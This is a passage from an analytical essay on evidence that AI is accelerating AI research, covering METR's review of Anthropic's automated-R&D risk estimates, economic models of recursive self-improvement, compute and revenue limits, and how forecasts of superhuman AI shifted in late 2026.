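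Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration will last. Even the hidden evidence wasn't decisive, since METR said much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

The process also had some problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it probably didn't set out to confirm it.

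Anthropic's statements had been more cautious than its data. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

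The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from mid-July's models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

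### Was Mythos a single jump?

For several months, Anthropic's fast year had a simpler explanation. Its models had improved along a fairly straight line on the AECI for two years, at about 14 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored nearly six points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

In July, Wiblin thought this was probably because Mythos was unusually large. It was rumoured to be about five times the size of Anthropic's previous Opus models, and larger models generally perform better. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released shortly after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line. Anthropic's progress also seemed to return to its old rate in the two months after Mythos Preview, even though its researchers were using Mythos heavily.

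On this account, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress by training a very large model early. Companies would do this every year or two as they got more chips, and each time progress would jump and then return to the old slope. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had similarly expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pre-training, with large returns, as it wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It had therefore changed its forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to clearly faster progress.

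Wiblin warned that he was relying on two data points only two months apart, and METR's later data are evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could still fit a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because their results kept improving faster than the old rate. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's own model reports, to 1.9.

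Progress can jump once and also be faster afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. This is an informal exercise on a handful of models, but it separates the jump from the change in slope, which a single trend line combines. If part of the 1.9 is a jump from model size, the lasting acceleration is smaller.

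Epoch AI's own index, which covers all companies, also rose quickly in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 at the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would have added under three points in that time instead of five. A week after Fable 5.2's result, Epoch put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

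Two months is too short to establish a new trend, especially since a period that ends with a record tends to look fast. The index rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Fable 5.2. That is 1.4 times the rate of the longer trend, the same ratio METR found when it included all developers. The match may be a coincidence, but it gives some reason to expect that progress across the industry has sped up by less than Anthropic's factor of 1.9.

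### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using METR's public findings. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

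1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that power.
2. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If they used to provide between half and two thirds of all progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.
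3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.
4. If the two are equally important and the computing power hasn't grown any faster, researchers' work must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
5. The easiest discoveries come first, so after several months of fast progress the researchers need to be faster still, perhaps by 10 times.

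A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results.

The fourth step does most of the work. In the standard economic model that Cotra uses, if methods improve m times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, the amount of research work must have risen by a factor of

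L = m^(1/a)

where a is how important researchers' work is compared with computing power, on a scale from zero to one. Cotra sets it at a half. Other values give very different answers:

| Importance of researchers' work (a) | Work needed if methods improve 2 times as fast | Work needed if methods improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

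Wiblin reads Anthropic's report on Mythos as showing that the company considers computing power much the more important of the two, which would make the top row the most relevant. But a 39-fold speed-up is hard to believe, so if computing power matters that much, AI's help is less likely to have caused most of the acceleration.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to her estimate. But METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge such speed-ups, so these reports don't strongly support her figure. Kwa estimated a speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Better models may have raised the speed-up a lot by October, and AI also helps with work other than coding. Unless these effects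 are large, the true acceleration is probably near the bottom of METR's range.

### Can faster research keep getting faster?

In her subtitle, Cotra writes that the acceleration, if it compounds, "implies superintelligence within a year". She calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes that better AI will keep speeding up the research that produces better AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

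Economists have begun to model how AI might accelerate its own development. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) describe a paper they wrote with seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which works through a series of simple models of this process. METR wants to use such models to judge whether to expect an acceleration.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on how much more work each improvement takes than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, and each time its efficiency doubles, a company can do twice as much research on the same chips. The first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months, the third takes about 3.4, and progress keeps speeding up. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 7.5 months, the third takes about 9.4, and progress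 slows down even though AI does all the research.

AI research seems to be getting harder. A researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet the time saved has only kept the field moving at about the same pace. Anthropic's research staff also grew from tens to thousands without radically speeding up the company's progress.

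Both examples suggest that researchers' output can increase without speeding up progress, because the problems get harder. But the increase was gradual in that period. If AI makes researchers much faster within a year or two, the problems may not get harder as quickly.

People would also have to hand over decisions that they still mostly make themselves. Wiblin describes a test in which Anthropic asked Mythos what it would have done in cases where the company's researchers thought they had chosen the wrong direction. AI judges preferred its suggestion 64% of the time, but these were choices the researchers already considered mistakes. Where they thought they had chosen well, Mythos had a better idea only 20% of the time. A company with these results would want the model's second opinion but would leave the decisions to its researchers.

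In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that fully automated AI research was on its way. He didn't expect it in 2026 but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with models behind the frontier, because the best models cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

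### Chips and money

Even perfect AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas and train their models. Wiblin reports that the computing power available for AI is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20%. The gap can last for a while because chip designs improve and chipmakers can switch capacity from phones and laptops to AI, but eventually there will be little capacity left to switch, so it can't last forever.

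Money sets a limit at about the same time. Wiblin puts the industry's investment at perhaps $600 billion in 2026. Over the past decade, the price of computing power fell by about 30% a year, so tripling computing power each year means multiplying spending by about 2.1 each year. Four more years of that would bring annual spending to nearly $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of what the world produces now. If prices stopped falling, as they seemed to in 2026, annual spending would reach almost $50 trillion.

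Revenue could pay for some of this growth. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. By the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year. Wiblin estimates that the industry's data centres will need to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. Sales could reach that level if they keep multiplying for another year or two, but sustaining the growth in computing power would then require several times more revenue.

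Reinforcement learning may reach a limit sooner. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training budget on it. Increasing that spending a hundredfold would only about double the total budget, but increasing it another hundredfold would multiply the total by about 50. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of training, but they can't repeat that once it has become a large part. If this expansion caused much of the faster progress since 2024, the slope could return to its earlier level well before 2030.

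By the autumn of 2026 there was no sign of that slowdown. METR found a speedup at Anthropic, even though training compute was not growing any faster. The limits on chips and money projected for 2030 may also arrive too late to settle the dispute. On the faster trend, the time horizon reaches a year of work in September 2028, before chips and money are likely to run short. On the slower trend, it reaches a year in April 2030, about when they might run short.

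### The cost of longer tasks

A rising horizon would mean less if AI companies were spending more and more on each task. An agent that needs $10,000 of computing power to do $5,000 of human work would raise the horizon on METR's chart, but it would cost twice as much as paying a person. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent uses rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, which makes long tasks expensive.

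But longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. In *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, one of the sources for Wiblin's review, Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research found that AI's cost stays near 3% of the human cost as tasks get longer. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, an agent would do an eight-hour task for about $24 and a month-long one for about $500.

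This removes one reason to expect the slope to flatten, since companies haven't achieved longer horizons by charging prices that customers will soon refuse to pay. It is weaker evidence about the total cost of using agents, because a person still has to check most of their work.

### From checkable work to messy work

All the measures that sped up consist mainly of well-specified tasks. According to Newsroom America, the central question about METR's November update is whether progress on these tasks carries over to messy ones. An example of a messy task is choosing a new research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

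This makes transfer important even for forecasts about checkable work. If AI can't learn to choose good research directions, people will have to keep choosing them, and their speed will limit the acceleration at Anthropic. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues had added, but thought understanding these abilities would take much more work.

The most specific evidence for weak transfer is Naam's comparison of extrapolated horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google. The horizons were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The original *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 110 at both companies.

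A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If internal horizons double every 4.3 months, as on the faster trend, they will reach today's extrapolated level in about 22 months, and AI will do the same work less than two years later than the chart suggests. If they double every eight months, that will take about 40 months, and the extrapolated level will by then be far higher.

To support his claim that the gap is growing, Naam points out that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Sceptics need this kind of evidence, but four months is a short time. Part of the gap may also come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from ECI scores because METR couldn't measure them directly. If those estimates are too high, real work lags by less than Naam calculates.

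In July, Wiblin thought no existing test could show whether AI was improving faster on tidy tasks or messy ones. The two kinds of improvement are hard to compare, since a 20% rise in a vending machine's profits has no obvious equivalent in mathematics. He suspected that progress on messy tasks was slower. Internal records like OpenAI's and Google's are better evidence because they track the same kind of work over time.

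### How the forecasts moved

METR's assessment changed many people's minds within days. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of its forecasters now expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the earliest forecast among them had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Such AI would be close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

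Others moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

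These forecasts agree partly because they use the same evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If METR's 1.9 includes a large jump from Mythos, or if benchmarks overstate what newer models can do, the forecasts that relied on that figure will all be wrong.

Some people saw the same evidence and changed their views less. Davidson became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research, and Naam rejects the extrapolations behind the shortest forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the world to change more slowly than the models do.

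Companies and governments could also choose to end the trend. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September called on the industry to slow down, and that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop ways to manage the pace. A deliberate slowdown would change the slope without showing that the technology had reached a limit, so a forecaster who expected superintelligence in 2028 could be right that it was possible by then but wrong about when it arrived.
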